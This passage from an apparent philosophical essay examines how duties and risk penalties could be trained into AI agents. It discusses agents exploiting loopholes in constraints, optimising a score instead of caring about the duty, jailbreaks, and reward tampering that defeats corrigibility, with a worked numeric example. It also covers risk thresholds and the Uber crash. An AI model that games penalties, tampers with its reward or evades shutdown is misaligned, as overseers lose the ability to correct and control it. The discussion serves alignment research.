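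Penalising accumulated risk still leaves some of the dangers. If the trainer penalises the agent's total future violations without discounting them, the agent has the same reason as D'Alessandro's agent to commit a violation now to avoid more later. Limiting the immediate risk of each act would prevent the killing but not the persuasion. If the penalty covers only the chance of at least one violation, a single certain death is penalised as much as extinction. And if the risk estimate includes every distant harm that an act might contribute to, the agent may be unable to do anything.

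D'Alessandro endorses an idea of Unruh's that might remedy this paralysis. The special reason against doing harm, as opposed to allowing it, applies only when an act raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. A trainer could therefore penalise the agent only when it makes someone's prospects worse. An agent that drove to the shops would still incur a small penalty for risking a crash, but none for changing who will be born.

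### Obeying a duty and caring about it

Barrington concedes that an agent will look for loopholes. An agent forbidden to kill people could instead make them so miserable that they take their own lives. The designer could forbid anything that leads to a death, but then nearly every act would carry some risk of violation, and the agent would be paralysed again. Scoring risk with a model of what people find harmful might help, since the designer wouldn't have to list every way of causing harm, but the agent could then look for harms that the model misses.

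The choice of reward also doesn't determine what the agent will care about. Three agents might earn the same reward for refusing to give the lethal painkiller, one because it doesn't want the patient to die, another because it wants a low risk score, and a third because it expects a penalty during training. If the trainer wrongly scores the drug as safe, only the first has a reason to point out the mistake. If the penalties stop, the third no longer has a reason to refuse.

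Rewarding compliance might still produce an agent that cares about its duties. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. An agent that was already fairly corrigible might then help its makers to keep it that way. A duty not to kill could similarly become stable if the agent wanted its future self to keep the duty. But if training has taught the agent only to keep its score low, it might prefer a future self that is scored more leniently.

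Acting morally may also take more than obeying constraints. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent on a bridge that can save someone from drowning only if it risks pushing another person off. The paper proposes teaching the agent which moral reasons outweigh others, so that a rescue can sometimes override a safety constraint. A risk threshold would allow the rescue if the risk was low enough. Letting moral reasons override the threshold would make the agent more flexible, but a mistaken agent could then override it when it shouldn't.

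### Can an optimiser respond to a duty at all?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems that work by maximising a score can never respond to norms, however good their training is. If this is right, a risk penalty can produce only an imitation of duty. According to Sarma, a system that responds to norms must treat some acts as impermissible, not just penalise them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to commit such an act, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma says an optimiser can do neither, because it converts everything it values into one score and always chooses the option that scores highest.

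In Sarma's example, factual accuracy contributes 100 points and user satisfaction normally contributes 10. The system will sacrifice accuracy whenever doing so brings 101 points of satisfaction, but it will never do so if satisfaction is capped at 50 points. Nayebi protects the off-switch in the same way, by limiting how much the task can contribute. Sarma would reply that a boundary isn't categorical if a large enough incentive would override it. That may be a good definition of a norm, but safety depends only on the incentives an agent can actually encounter.

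Sarma's point is stronger for language models, whose designers can't easily limit every influence on an answer. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model do something it normally refuses. Sarma explains them as cases where complying scores higher than refusing.

Sarma also rejects lexicographic ordering, arguing that the agent must decide when to stop improving its first goal and start on its second, which reveals how much of the first it will give up. Under a strict ordering, the agent never makes this decision, because the second goal only breaks ties. The objection applies to versions with a tolerance, but these let the agent sacrifice some of the first goal only within that tolerance.

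The weakest premise is that maximisation determines everything a trained system does. Reward changes a network's weights during training, but the finished network can produce an answer without using the reward. Sarma makes a similar distinction when explaining why humans can respond to norms. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but their brains don't calculate it before every act. A trained network might likewise contain a mechanism that makes it stop at a boundary, even though training selected that mechanism for its effect on reward.

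Sarma thinks such a mechanism should work more like a watchdog timer, which restarts a frozen computer without working out why it froze. It can't rely on reasoning, because whatever has corrupted the system's reasoning might corrupt the mechanism too, and checking it would take a second mechanism, which would need a third. Barrington's vetoer could work this way, but Sarma thinks an external filter helps people manage an instrument but doesn't make the instrument an agent. Sarma adds that no outside observer could prove that a system has the right internal mechanism. Engineers can at least test whether the system stops, which is all Barrington's safety arguments require.

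### Could others exploit an agent with duties?

If the coherence argument is right, capable agents might not keep duties that break the axioms of expected-utility theory. As Thornley sets it out, the argument is that agents are liable to choose a strategy that is worse than some available alternative unless they act as if they maximise expected utility, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose such strategies, so they will act as if they maximise expected utility. Philosophers support the argument with examples called money pumps. For instance, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

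Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. The famous theorems show that an agent that satisfies certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility, but not that an agent that breaks an axiom will choose a worse strategy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Gustafsson, who gives the fullest set of money-pump arguments, first argues that an agent must be able to compare all its options and then relies on this to defend the other axioms. Petersen has since described a rule that protects agents with gaps in their preferences from money pumps. Barrington's agent can't use this rule, though, because its rounded scores let it compare every pair of acts.

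Such an agent looks exploitable. Ronnie should pull the trigger of his revolver only while he doesn't know which chamber is loaded. He might pay a trader for a machine that will pull it for him. The trader could then tell him where the bullet is and charge him a little to cancel the machine. Ronnie would pay to cancel wherever the bullet was, so he would have paid twice to end up not firing, which he could have done for free.

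Barrington replies that absolutists don't judge acts only by their outcomes, so an agent that gives up value to keep a duty hasn't failed by its own standards. This explains why Ronnie would cancel the machine, but not why he should pay for it. A better defence is that Ronnie can think ahead, and won't buy the machine if he knows he will cancel it. Training on whole episodes could teach an agent to do the same, because both payments reduce its return. Thinking ahead doesn't make Ronnie a maximiser of expected value, since he still won't fire once he knows where the bullet is.

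### Will training wear the duties away?

Even if nobody exploits the agent, training might teach it to abandon a duty that reduces its reward. Barrington answers that killing never benefits the agent under a risk-sensitive reward or a vetoer, so it has no incentive to drop the duty.

This is a good reply as long as the trainer keeps using the same reward and the penalty is large enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also points out that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, counts as maximising some utility function. So we can't tell from coherence alone whether an agent will keep its duties.

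After training, the reward may no longer shape the agent's behaviour. If developers stop updating the network, further training can't weaken the agent's commitment to its duties, but it also can't correct the agent in unfamiliar situations. If a customer trains it further and rewards only completed tasks, the incentive to take hidden risks returns. Dong and colleagues saw three models become less safe under a reward based on outcomes. An agent that designs its own successor might also leave out a duty that it learned only through penalties. Nayebi's longer-term version therefore requires successors to be corrigible too.

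A capable agent might tamper with its own reward. Nayebi proves that maximising a single stream of reward can't guarantee corrigibility in every environment where the agent could replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. Suppose normal rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Normal rewards then total at most 100, so a deduction of 101 is enough to deter any ordinary forbidden act. But if tampering gives the agent 2.1 at every later step, its discounted total is about 208. Even after losing 101, the agent has about 107, which is more than it could earn honestly, and the trainer can no longer penalise it for anything else. Barrington's reply therefore needs either a separate safeguard that keeps the reward out of the agent's reach or an agent that cares about the duty itself.

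### Who should choose the risk threshold?

A company that gives an agent a risk threshold is making a decision on behalf of everyone the agent might harm. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) apply the legal distinction between recklessness and negligence to this decision. A driver who knows the brakes are bad and drives anyway is reckless, while one who has never had them checked is negligent. By the same standard, a developer is negligent if they release an agent without testing how it handles risk, and reckless if they find that it takes unacceptable risks and release it anyway.

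Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers could let users choose from several agents with different attitudes to risk, and publish each agent's record. A travel assistant's record might include how many flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports. Users who choose an agent take on some responsibility for the risk. Developers might still refuse to offer some agents, such as a financial assistant that puts all its client's money into lottery tickets.

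If a developer doesn't know what a user would want, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. For example, a carpool driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to be late because of repairs. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this recommendation assumes losses matter more than missed gains. A client whose financial assistant is too cautious also has grounds for complaint.

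Their objection is weaker when the agent risks breaching a duty, because the person in danger is often someone other than the user. A passenger who hates being late might want a driverless car to go 30 mph over the speed limit, but pedestrians haven't agreed to the extra danger. Users can reasonably choose how much of their own money to risk, but they shouldn't be able to raise the agent's threshold for the risk of killing other people.

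Developers have an interest in a lenient threshold too, so there is a case for an outside standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI agents should have a duty of reasonable care, which means taking as much care to prevent harm as a reasonable person would in similar circumstances. Courts already apply this standard to people, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. A threshold based on it would also have to account for how often an agent acts. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept 100 of them because the wins should outweigh the losses. But safe trips don't cancel out deaths, so a risk that seems reasonable for one driver on one trip may be far too high for a system that makes a million trips.

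Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe what can happen when a company sets the threshold itself. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. Its replacement delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms, and the car alerted its test driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The chair of the US safety board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture", but prosecutors charged only the test driver.
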